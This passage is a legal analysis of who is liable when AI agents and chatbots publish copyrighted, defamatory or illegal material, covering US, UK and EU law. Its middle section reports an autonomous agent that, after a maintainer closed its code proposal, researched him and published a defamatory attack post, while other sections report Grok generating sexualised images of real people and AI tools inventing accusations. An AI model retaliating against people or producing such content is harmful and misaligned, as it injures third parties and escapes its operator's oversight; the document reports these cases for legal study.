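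English courts usually start from that licence fee when they calculate damages, because English law sets no fixed sum per work. A claimant gets no damages if the infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the work was under copyright. This rule would help a defendant whose agent copied a photograph that looks Victorian, but would hardly help if the agent copied a magazine article from 2015.

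### Suing the company for the owner's copying

Even if the owner is the direct infringer, the photographers may prefer to sue the subscription company because it has more money. American courts have developed two ways to hold one party liable for another's infringement.

Vicarious infringement applies to a defendant who profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if the defendant does not know about the infringement. Courts have applied this rule to the owner of an entertainment venue where performers played music without a licence. The subscription company can supervise the agent because it runs it and could block sources or require approval before publication. Direct profit is harder to show. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Fourth Circuit held that an internet provider did not profit directly from its customers'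 music piracy when they paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. The shop owner's subscription works in the same way. A company that charged for every file saved would be at greater risk of liability, though it would earn as much from lawful files.

The other route, contributory infringement, became much narrower in 2026. Lower courts had held defendants liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Cox had received repeated notices that particular subscribers were downloading pirated music, and had kept them connected. A jury awarded $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). The Fourth Circuit threw out the award but upheld the finding of contributory infringement.

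On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding too. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the new test, under which a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A claimant can prove this intent in only two ways, by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement. Knowing that some customers will infringe, and continuing to serve them, is not enough.

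All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. But Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had gone too far by ruling out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She also thought internet providers would now have little reason to meet the conditions of the statutory copyright safe harbour.

A general-purpose agent service is not tailored to infringement, but it could still be liable for inducement if, for example, it advertised its agent as a way to republish magazines without paying for them. Without evidence of that kind, the photographers have little chance of a contributory claim against the subscription company or the developer, even after sending the company a list of the forty works. The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to sue technology companies that supply tools but do not infringe copyright themselves. Whether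 an agent company belongs in that group depends on who made the copies, so the old requirement of volitional conduct matters more after *Cox*. An internet provider only carries what its customers send and receive, whereas an agent company's software finds, saves and uploads the work.

### What a defamation claimant must show

Under American law, a defamation claimant must prove that the defendant published a false and defamatory statement of fact, was at fault in doing so, and caused damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. Publication means communicating the statement to someone other than the person it concerns, so a single email can be enough.

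The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person who can prove a loss might need to show only negligence, the law professor Eugene Volokh told Lawfare. The Supreme Court has barred states from holding publishers and broadcasters liable without fault for defaming private people.

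*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which established the actual malice rule, concerned an advertisement containing errors that the newspaper could have caught by checking its own earlier stories. The Supreme Court held that having those stories in its files did not mean the newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to know. An owner who never opened the agent's files could make the same argument against a public figure. That argument would not defeat a claim by the mechanic, a private person who only has to prove negligence.

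American AI cases so far mostly concern chatbots and search tools. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was involved in embezzlement. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the three independent grounds on which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the text as fact, that Walters had not proved fault, and that he had no recoverable damages. The journalist had seen several warnings about errors and had worked out that the claim was false.

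Other claimants have had stronger grounds. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over a statement that the company says Google's AI tool invented. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts and that Wolf River wants more than $100 million. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July 2026 to dismiss an activist's Delaware claim over 22 statements by Google's AI products, including allegedly invented accusations of rape. Starbuck, the activist, had first complained to Google in December 2023. The judge could infer from the complaint that other people had received the statements, but stressed that Delaware's standard is low at this stage. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

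A chatbot's false statement may reach only one sceptical reader. It is much easier to prove that other people received a false statement when an agent posts it on a public website, and those readers may see no warning that software chose or wrote the words.

### Publishing words nobody read

The accusation against the mechanic was copied from an existing article, but that is not in itself a defence. In American and English law, a person who repeats a libel can be liable as if they had written it. The rules are more lenient for those who only pass on copies, such as bookshops and libraries.

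In England a main publisher can be liable for defamation however careful it was. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden it called Artemus Jones. A barrister of that name won £1,750, and it did not matter whether the newspaper had meant him. The courts created the defence of innocent dissemination for distributors, but it failed in *Vizetelly v Mudie's Select Library* (1900). A book's publishers had advertised in trade papers asking for copies back because of a libel, but nobody at Mudie's noticed and the library kept lending the book. A director admitted that risking an occasional libel action was cheaper than employing someone to read the stock. Owners who let agents publish without review save money in much the same way.

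The modern version of the defence is in section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996. The defendant must show that they:

- were not the author, editor or commercial publisher of the statement;
- took reasonable care over its publication;
- did not know, and had no reason to believe, that they were contributing to the publication of something defamatory.

The shop owner did not write the article and is not in the publishing business. But the Act treats anyone with responsibility for the decision to publish a statement as an editor, and the owner told the agent to publish what it collected. Honest ignorance does not protect the owner if that instruction makes them an editor. Otherwise, they still have to explain why reading only the front page was reasonable care.

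The owner might argue instead that they never published the words. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), an English judge required knowing involvement in publishing the relevant words, and ruled in favour of internet providers that had only carried other people's messages. The owner knew about the archive but not about the accusation. Their argument is less persuasive than the providers' because the shop commissioned the archive and put its name on it. Once the mechanic complains, the owner can no longer make this argument, and they also lose the statutory defence if they leave the article up.

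An English claimant must also show that the words caused, or are likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Tedone expects this to defeat many claims over AI answers that only one or two people saw. The mechanic has a better case if the shop's customers could also become the mechanic's customers.

In the United States, the mechanic may never get that far, because a federal statute, Section 230, often protects people who repost other people's words online. If it does not apply, the dispute will be about whether the owner took reasonable care. A newspaper is not usually negligent if it prints a reputable news agency's story without rechecking it, unless something looks wrong. The owner could make the same argument if the article came from an established magazine. The argument would be weaker if the article came from an anonymous web page, and the owner did not know which kind of source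 the agent had used.

### The MJ Rathbun post

Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) described a hypothetical agent that overhears its owner complaining about a colleague and attacks the colleague on Twitter with damaging lies. It suggested that vicarious liability might provide a precedent. Five years later, something similar happened to Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whose dispute with a coding agent Yao divides into stages.

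Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. The agent proposed a change to speed up part of matplotlib's code. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. On 11 February 2026 the agent published a post of about 1,100 words that named him in its title. The post called him a prejudiced gatekeeper who felt threatened by AI and was protecting a "little fiefdom".

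The agent also published its own account, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It describes how the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions, noted that the project had accepted his 25 per cent speed-up but refused the agent's 36 per cent one, wrote a "scathing" post, and then linked to the post from the closed proposal. One of the lessons it records is "Research is weaponizable".

Nobody traced the person behind the agent. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and the operator did so after six days. In a statement reproduced by Shambaugh, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and said they had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied "you respond,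 dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" is probably missing.

The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to champion free speech. It prohibited obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information, then added, "Everything else is fair game." It did not mention attacking people. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

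How independently the agent acted remains uncertain. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short commentary on Shambaugh's post, Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack unprompted, but noted that a person could easily tell it to. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the post appeared eight hours in. He put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human had only pretended to be an agent at 5 per cent.

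The agent soon published an apology that began "I crossed a line", a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, but the attack stayed online. The operator claimed to have responded to the agent's reports of criticism only by telling it to "act more professional". A comment posted by the agent mentions further guidance after the incident, to "work out issues with maintainers" and stop arguing, but Shambaugh considered the comment too confused to rely on. The agent kept running until the operator came forward. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which applied only if the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh. Ars Technica did take down an article about the dispute after Shambaugh discovered that it contained quotations he never wrote, and the site admitted that AI had invented them.

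### Whether Shambaugh could win a claim

Publication would be easy to prove, because the post was on a public website and the operator had set the agent up to blog there. The lack of review would not change that, although the operator could still dispute whether they were the post's publisher. Section 230 would probably not help the operator, since it does not protect AI-generated content, according to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

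The hard part is finding a false statement of fact. Under *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), an American claimant cannot win a defamation claim over an opinion unless it states or implies something that can be proved false. The post mixes several kinds of statement.

| What the post alleged | Probable treatment in an American court |
|---|---|
| Shambaugh is prejudiced, insecure and a gatekeeper | Opinion or insult |
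| He refused the code because he felt threatened | Probably opinion, since it guesses at a motive from facts the post describes |
| He closed the proposal because it came from an AI agent | Fact, but substantially true |
| He hid comments from other bots | Fact that someone could check, but not very damaging even if false |

Shambaugh also says that the post presented "hallucinated details as truth". These details would be the best basis for a claim, but he would have to identify each one and show that it was both false and damaging. An invented error in his code might not be damaging enough, while an invented accusation that he had taken money to reject contributions would be more likely to qualify.

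He would then have to prove fault. The operator might call him a public figure because matplotlib is widely used, but his fame outside programming came largely from the attack, and the Supreme Court has held that a defendant cannot turn someone into a public figure by defaming them. If he is a private person, he has good evidence of carelessness: the operator gave an agent a combative personality and a public blog, and told it not to ask before responding. Actual malice, which a public figure must prove, would be much harder to show unless the operator directed the attack, because a person who has not read a post can hardly have doubted whether it was true.

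Damages are another weak point. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. That suggests those readers took the post seriously, unlike the journalist in *Walters*. But they could side with the agent over whether projects should accept AI contributions without believing anything false about Shambaugh, and he has said that his own account of events had worked for the time being. He has not reported losing a job or a contract, whereas Wolf River can point to lost customers.

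An English court would also separate opinion from fact, but the operator might have more trouble defending the opinions. The defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and an operator who never read the post did not hold the opinions in it. When someone else wrote the words, the defence fails if the defendant knew or ought to have known that the author did not hold the opinion. Here the author was software, which the law does not treat as holding opinions. The operator could therefore lose a defence that would have protected a human blogger who wrote the same words and meant them. Shambaugh would still have to show serious harm.

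On the published facts, an American defamation claim over the insults alone would probably fail, and the success of a claim over an invented detail would depend on the detail. Shambaugh would also need to find out who operated the agent. He could sue the unnamed operator and ask a court to order GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, to disclose what it knows about the operator. American courts often refuse such orders until the claimant has produced evidence of a viable claim, so he would have to identify the false statements before learning who was responsible for them.

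## What protects websites and other intermediaries

The mechanic's quickest remedy may be to pursue the web host, which can delete the false article in a minute. But the host only stores what its customers upload, and American and European law gives such companies special protection from liability. Lawmakers reasoned that a service liable for every file would have to check them all, which is impractical, or delete anything that drew a complaint. The protection covers other people's material, and it is hard to decide whose material an agent's output is.

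### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects anyone who provides or uses an online service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". An information content provider is any person or entity responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. *AI and Liability*, a June 2026 essay, says the law let internet companies act as carriers or publishers, whichever suited them.

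The section blocks defamation claims and most other civil claims that treat a service as the publisher of someone else's words, even after the service receives a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown person posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number as the contact. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. The Fourth Circuit ruled for AOL, reasoning that liability after notice would encourage services to delete whatever anyone objected to. The host of the bicycle archive could therefore ignore the mechanic's letter and still defeat a defamation claim.

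A service loses the protection if it helps to create what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched people by their answers. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover those questions and answers but did cover what users wrote in an open comments box.

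Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Prosecutors can charge a host that knowingly keeps the CSAM image online, and the photographers can sue for copyright infringement. Most courts apply the criminal exception only to prosecutions, so Section 230 may block a victim's civil claim based on a CSAM offence.

The section also protects the owner, because it covers a "user" as well as a provider. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), Ilena Rosenthal had reposted another person's article on internet newsgroups. The article accused a doctor of stalking. The California Supreme Court held that she was a protected user, even though she had chosen to repost it. The shop owner's agent did much the same with the article about the mechanic, so the owner has a good defence in the United States if the agent copied the text unchanged.

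An intermediary is protected only if the original author meant the words for the internet, or appeared to. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the editor of a newsletter on museum security had published an email accusing a lawyer of owning art stolen by the Nazis. The sender said he had never expected it to appear online. The Ninth Circuit held that the editor's protection depended on whether a reasonable person in his position would have thought the email was for publication. Text from a magazine's public website easily passes that test, but if an agent publishes a private letter from a badly secured folder, its owner may have no defence.

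The owner's position is much weaker if the agent wrote the words itself, for example by adding the caption "mechanic convicted of theft" to a photograph. The agent is not a person, so some human or company must be the content provider. On the tool view, the caption is the owner's statement. The owner could reply that the subscription company provided the caption because its software composed it, and the company would say the owner ordered it. Both may lose, because the statute covers anyone responsible "in part" and allows several content providers for the same words.

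Developers and deployers can find their best argument in Section 230's definition of an online service, which includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". That fairly describes an agent that collects articles. If the agent republishes a magazine article word for word, the company can argue that it provided only this kind of software and that the magazine supplied the words. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated an algorithm's recommendations as the platform's own expression and refused to apply Section 230 to them. Under that approach, a company could be liable for its agent's choice of an article even if someone else wrote it. The Fourth Circuit took a different view of Facebook's algorithms in 2025.

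Text that the agent composes is harder to defend. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch said that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and digesting content, and that Section 230 does not protect it. His remark is not binding, and the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230. But it fits the statute's wording, especially where the model generates a claim that appears in none of its sources.

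### The copyright safe harbour

Hosts facing copyright claims rely instead on section 512 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1998. It protects a service from damages for infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user" if the service:

- has registered a contact for copyright complaints with the Copyright Office;
- has a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, and applies it;
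- does not know of the infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement apparent;
- removes the material quickly once it knows, or once it receives a valid notice;
- does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

The service does not have to monitor its users or look for infringement. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that knowledge ends the protection only when it concerns specific infringing items. A host that knows only in general that customers upload stolen photographs is still protected, but when a photographer sends it a list of the forty works and their locations, it has to take them down to stay protected.

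The shop owner can contest the removal with a counter-notice, and the host can restore the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the photographer sues. But the owner must declare, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, which is hard to do without ever having looked at the works.

Section 512 does not protect the owner from the photographers' claim, because the owner published the material on the shop's own site and was not storing it for anyone else. The subscription company has a better argument because it does store files for a customer, but the customer did not choose them. *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017) suggests how a court might treat that. LiveJournal ran a celebrity gossip community whose moderators reviewed users' submissions and published only about a third of them. The Ninth Circuit held that if the moderators were LiveJournal's legal agents,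 the posts might have gone up at the company's direction rather than the users'. An autonomous agent that searches several hundred pages and decides which pictures to keep does more choosing than those moderators did.

The words "by reason of the storage" also limit the company's protection, because they do not clearly cover the earlier step in which its software fetched a photograph from another website. The company could face a claim for direct infringement over that first copy even if its complaints system worked perfectly.

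Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*, hosts have needed the safe harbour less, because continuing to serve a known infringer is no longer enough for contributory liability. The safe harbour still matters for direct and vicarious claims.

### The hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act

The EU has a single rule for almost every kind of illegal content. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), carried over from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, exempts a host from liability for information that a customer asked it to store. The exemption applies only if the host has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content and, for damages claims, is unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that gains such knowledge or awareness keeps the exemption only if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access.

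The exemption covers criminal liability and copyright as well as defamation, although a separate directive sets stricter copyright rules for large platforms where users share works. A court can still order a host to end an infringement. The UK kept a similar hosting rule when it left the EU.

A complaint gives a host actual knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without detailed legal examination. A complaint that identifies the CSAM image would meet this test. The mechanic's complaint might not, because the host cannot tell from the article whether the mechanic stole anything. The mechanic should attach evidence, such as a court record or a retraction by the original publisher.

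Article 8 prohibits member states from imposing on hosts a general duty to monitor what they store or to look actively for illegal activity. Under Article 7, a host does not lose the exemption merely because it checks voluntarily and in good faith.

The position of the archive's web host, which stored the files and had no part in choosing them, is therefore roughly as follows.

| Content | United States | European Union |
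|---|---|---|
| CSAM image | No crime without knowledge; must report it once it knows | Exempt until it knows, then must remove it quickly |
| Forty copyrighted works | Section 512 protects it if it removes them after notice | Exempt until it knows, then must remove them quickly |
| Article about the mechanic | Section 230 protects it even after notice | Exempt until a complaint makes the illegality clear |

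The exemption does not cover the shop owner, who is the host's customer. The subscription company can probably claim it for storing the agent's files, but not if the agent's selection counts as the company's own activity. EU law denies the exemption to a provider that supplied the material or whose active role gives it knowledge or control of the material.

### The German rulings on Google's AI summaries

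In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, a Munich court considered that last possibility in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", and that search produced a summary that began "Yes" and accused the firm of dubious business practices. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the first source cited in the summary was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher. The publisher complained on 2 February, and eight days later a search still returned much the same text.

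The court (LG München I, 2026) held that the summaries were Google's own statements because Google had composed them with new wording and structure and had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Article 6 of the DSA did not protect Google because it was doing more than hosting. The judges also refused to treat the summaries as leniently as German law treats search results, since people can use the internet without the summaries. Google argued that readers could check the links, but the court answered that an author is still liable for a statement that readers can disprove.

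The publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusations. Much the same is true when an agent invents a fact while writing a caption.

The ruling granted only a preliminary injunction, which does not require fault, whereas a German claim for damages usually does. Because the publisher had complained, the court did not decide whether Google had to check a summary only after a complaint. Google told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). The judgment is not final, and there appears to have been no appeal decision by early December 2026.

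Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google. A perfume company had objected to summaries that named cheaper imitations of its scents. LG Berlin II (2026) held that Google was not using the trade marks in its own commercial communication, and had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that these summaries largely kept to the search results and linked each statement to its source. The two decisions are compatible, partly because the legal test in trade mark law differs from the test in the law on reputation. Other German courts have tended towards Munich's view. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and expects the Federal Court of Justice to consider the question in the Hamm case.

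If German judges applied this reasoning to the archive, they would treat the captions as new statements and the copied article as still somebody else's. The Munich court thought Google could have compared its summaries with their sources. The subscription company could do the same with its agent's captions, since the log records where everything came from. But this check would not catch the accusation against the mechanic, which matches its source exactly.

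It is less clear whose statement a caption would be. Google's summaries appeared on Google's own page, whereas the archive carries the shop's name, so an ordinary reader would take its captions as the shop's. But the Munich court also relied on Google's control of the algorithms, which suggests that the captions would be statements by the company behind the agent.

### Russmedia and personal data

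In December 2025, the EU Court of Justice opened another way around the hosting exemption. The case began in August 2018, when an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), one Romanian court awarded her €7,000, another ruled for Russmedia because it was merely a host, and a third asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

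The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so it shared responsibility for how the data was used. Such a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as data about a person's sex life, before they appear. It must check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and otherwise refuse publication unless another GDPR exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying by other sites. The e-Commerce Directive's hosting exemption does not relieve it of these duties.

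No one can appeal this answer, and the Romanian court must follow it in deciding the woman's case. Taylor Wessing (2025) expects the same result under the DSA, which now contains the exemption. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes the decision as departing from long-standing case law and introducing strict monitoring before publication. Such monitoring is hard to reconcile with the spirit of Article 8, even if a check limited to sensitive data is not "general" monitoring.

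Commentators disagree about how far the judgment extends. A commentary on LexBlog warns against drawing broad conclusions from a severe breach of privacy involving sensitive data. Orrick's *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?* (2025) points to Russmedia's terms, which let it use customers' content for its own purposes, including marketing. A web host that claims no such right is in a safer position than an agent company that reserves the right to train its models on customers' files, because the agent company looks more like Russmedia.

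The judgment matters most for the leaked nude photograph of the cyclist. If the archive were in the EU, the shop owner would almost certainly be a controller because the owner decided to publish the collection. The subscription company might be one too. Neither could defend against a GDPR claim by showing that the photograph came down within an hour. The CSAM image raises the same GDPR problem as well as the criminal one.

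### Grok

In the Grok affair, the developer, the deployer and the host belonged to the same corporate group. xAI developed the chatbot Grok and offered it on the social network X, which joined the group in 2025. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress them. Grok generated the image and posted it as a public reply, so nobody needed to upload it.

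Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 CSAM images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated this figure from a sample and counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, so some may fall outside the legal definition. AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those images showed people presenting as women. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

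X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This treats Grok as a tool and the user as the source. The argument is somewhat persuasive for holding users responsible if they wanted the images, but it does not convincingly protect the company. The user supplied a photograph of a clothed person, and the model added what made the result unlawful. Roommates.com lost its protection under Section 230 for a similar contribution. If a user had made the picture with another company's software and posted it on X, X could have claimed protection as a host.

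The main regulatory cases concern the company's own duties to assess and reduce risk, so they do not depend on who made a particular image. These duties apply even if the company is exempt from liability for individual posts.

The UK media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026 over sexualised imagery involving X's chatbot, Grok. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its assessment of the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to the service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Cress and McMahon, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, 2026). Three days after the investigation opened, X announced measures to stop people editing pictures to create such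 imagery. Ofcom called that a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, and the UK Information Commissioner began a separate one (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*).

In *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request made in January, Ofcom confirmed that it had not yet issued any notice of contravention. Ofcom (2026) published another update on the investigation in October, but no final decision appears to have followed.

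The Online Safety Act, as it stood when the case began, mainly covered search services, pornography sites and services where users encounter one another's content. A chatbot that answers one person privately, without searching the web, could fall outside it. An agent that saves files to its owner's private storage raises a similar problem, but if it posted them on a social network, the Act's duties would apply to the network.

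The European Commission is investigating X under the DSA, and Vergnolle describes the case as still pending on 3 December 2026. The DSA requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. X had published three annual reports on those risks without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, very large platforms will have to include in their reports any agent they add to their services.

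The Commission's €120 million fine against X concerned other breaches of the DSA, including deceptive blue checkmarks, and X is challenging it at the EU's General Court with support from the US government, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The EU also banned AI "nudification" tools from 2 December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new bans will help if regulators do not enforce existing rules.

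Claimants in the United States have sued xAI. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok had produced sexualised images of her. xAI is also accused of training its model on CSAM and failing to use "industry-standard guardrails". In December 2026, Vergnolle still reported these as allegations, not court findings.

### Removal and reporting duties

Some duties apply even to a service that is not liable for the content. The Take It Down Act gives a covered platform 48 hours to remove an intimate image after it receives a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. The request must be written and signed, identify the image and its location, and state in good faith that the person did not consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and delete known identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure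 for handling requests, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

Covered platforms are mainly public websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for users' content, such as X. An ordinary web host probably is not one, because it rents out space for other people's sites rather than running a forum. The shop's archive is not a forum either, because only the shop's agent fills it. If the agent published the cyclist's photograph there, the cyclist might be unable to use the 48-hour rule against anyone, although the rule would work well if the agent had posted the picture on a social network.

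The UK is also adding duties. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

For CSAM, American law requires online services to report the material instead of relying on the victim to complain. Under section 2258A of the criminal code, a service that gains actual knowledge of apparent CSAM on its systems must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible and preserve the contents of the report for a year. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. The duty covers services that provide communications or remote storage to the public, which probably includes the web host and the subscription company. It probably does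 not cover a developer that only publishes a model for others to download.

Under the same section, a service does not have to monitor its customers or search for CSAM. One reason is constitutional, since if the government compelled companies to search private files, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the state and needed a warrant. As a side effect, a company that never looks for CSAM has nothing to report.

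It is uncertain when a company that checks content automatically acquires actual knowledge. An employee who opens the agent's storage and recognises the image clearly has it. Whether an unread filter alert counts is as doubtful here as in a prosecution over the image itself, although a prosecutor could answer that the company built the filter to find such images. Under the EU's narrower reporting duty, a host must tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The DSA's preamble gives child sexual abuse offences as an example.

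Failing to report can also lead to a civil claim that Section 230 does not block. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), two boys had been coerced into making sexual videos at 13, and Twitter left the videos online for days after learning of them. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims over the failure to remove the videos, but it allowed a claim that Twitter had not reported the videos promptly, because reporting does not require a service to act as a publisher. The child in the archive's image could try the same argument against the subscription company only if its staff had found the picture and did not report it.

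## Claims against the developer for negligence or a defective product

Section 230 and the hosting exemption mostly protect companies from claims over other people's content, so a victim may do better to base a claim on the agent itself. Suppose the developer of the bicycle shop's agent released it without a filter that compares downloads with lists of known abuse images or a step that asks the owner before anything goes online. The victim could sue for negligence, arguing that releasing the agent in that state was careless, or for product liability, arguing that the agent was defective. Neither claim requires proof that anyone knew about a particular file. The victim could also sue the subscription company, because it could have added both safeguards when it configured the agent.

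### What a negligence claimant must prove

A negligence claim over the archive could fail on duty, breach, causation or damage.

American courts usually hold that anyone who creates a risk of physical injury owes a duty of care to the people at risk. They are much less willing to recognise a duty when the loss is only financial or emotional, and English courts are similarly cautious. Republishing the CSAM image harms the child in it psychologically. Many American states allow claims for negligently caused distress only in limited situations, such as when the claimant was in physical danger, so the child's claim could fail for lack of a duty of care.

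Negligence is even less useful to the others. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that restate a copyright claim, so the photographers cannot avoid *Cox* by suing for negligence instead. Courts generally expect people to pursue complaints about reputation, like the mechanic's, as defamation.

If the developer owed a duty of care, the court weighs how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it. A large company can cheaply filter files against lists of known illegal material, as big online services have done with uploads for years. A small developer has a better excuse for not filtering, because the organisations that keep the lists share them only with companies they have vetted. Requiring the owner's approval would make an agent less useful, since people buy agents to avoid being asked, but the developer could have required it only for public posting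 and let the agent search and download freely.

The developer would not have a complete defense just because competitors also sell agents without these safeguards. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The Second Circuit held the tugs' owner liable even though few tugs carried radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

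The claimant must also show that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented the harm.

| Content | Filter for known abuse images | Approval before posting |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM image | Stops it if the image is on the list | Helps only if the owner looks at that file |
| Forty copyrighted works | No effect | Helps if the screen shows where each work came from and the owner checks |
| Article about the mechanic | No effect | Helps only if the owner reads the article and doubts it |

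The developer would point out that this owner read only the front page and would probably have approved several hundred files with one click. The claim about the filter is therefore stronger, provided the image was already on a list.

Damage is hard to measure when many people have contributed to it. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a man possessed two abuse images of a woman whom the courts called Amy. She asked him for almost $3.4 million, her total loss from the circulation of such images among thousands of people. The Supreme Court held that he owed only an amount that reflected his own part in causing that loss. The case concerned restitution in a criminal sentence, but a civil court would face the same problem with a single upload to a shop's website.

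A developer who takes reasonable care is not liable in negligence for illegal content that its agent distributes anyway. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. For example, if the developer had installed a good filter but the image was too new to be on any list of known illegal images, the child depicted would have no negligence claim against the developer.

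### Proving that a safer design was possible

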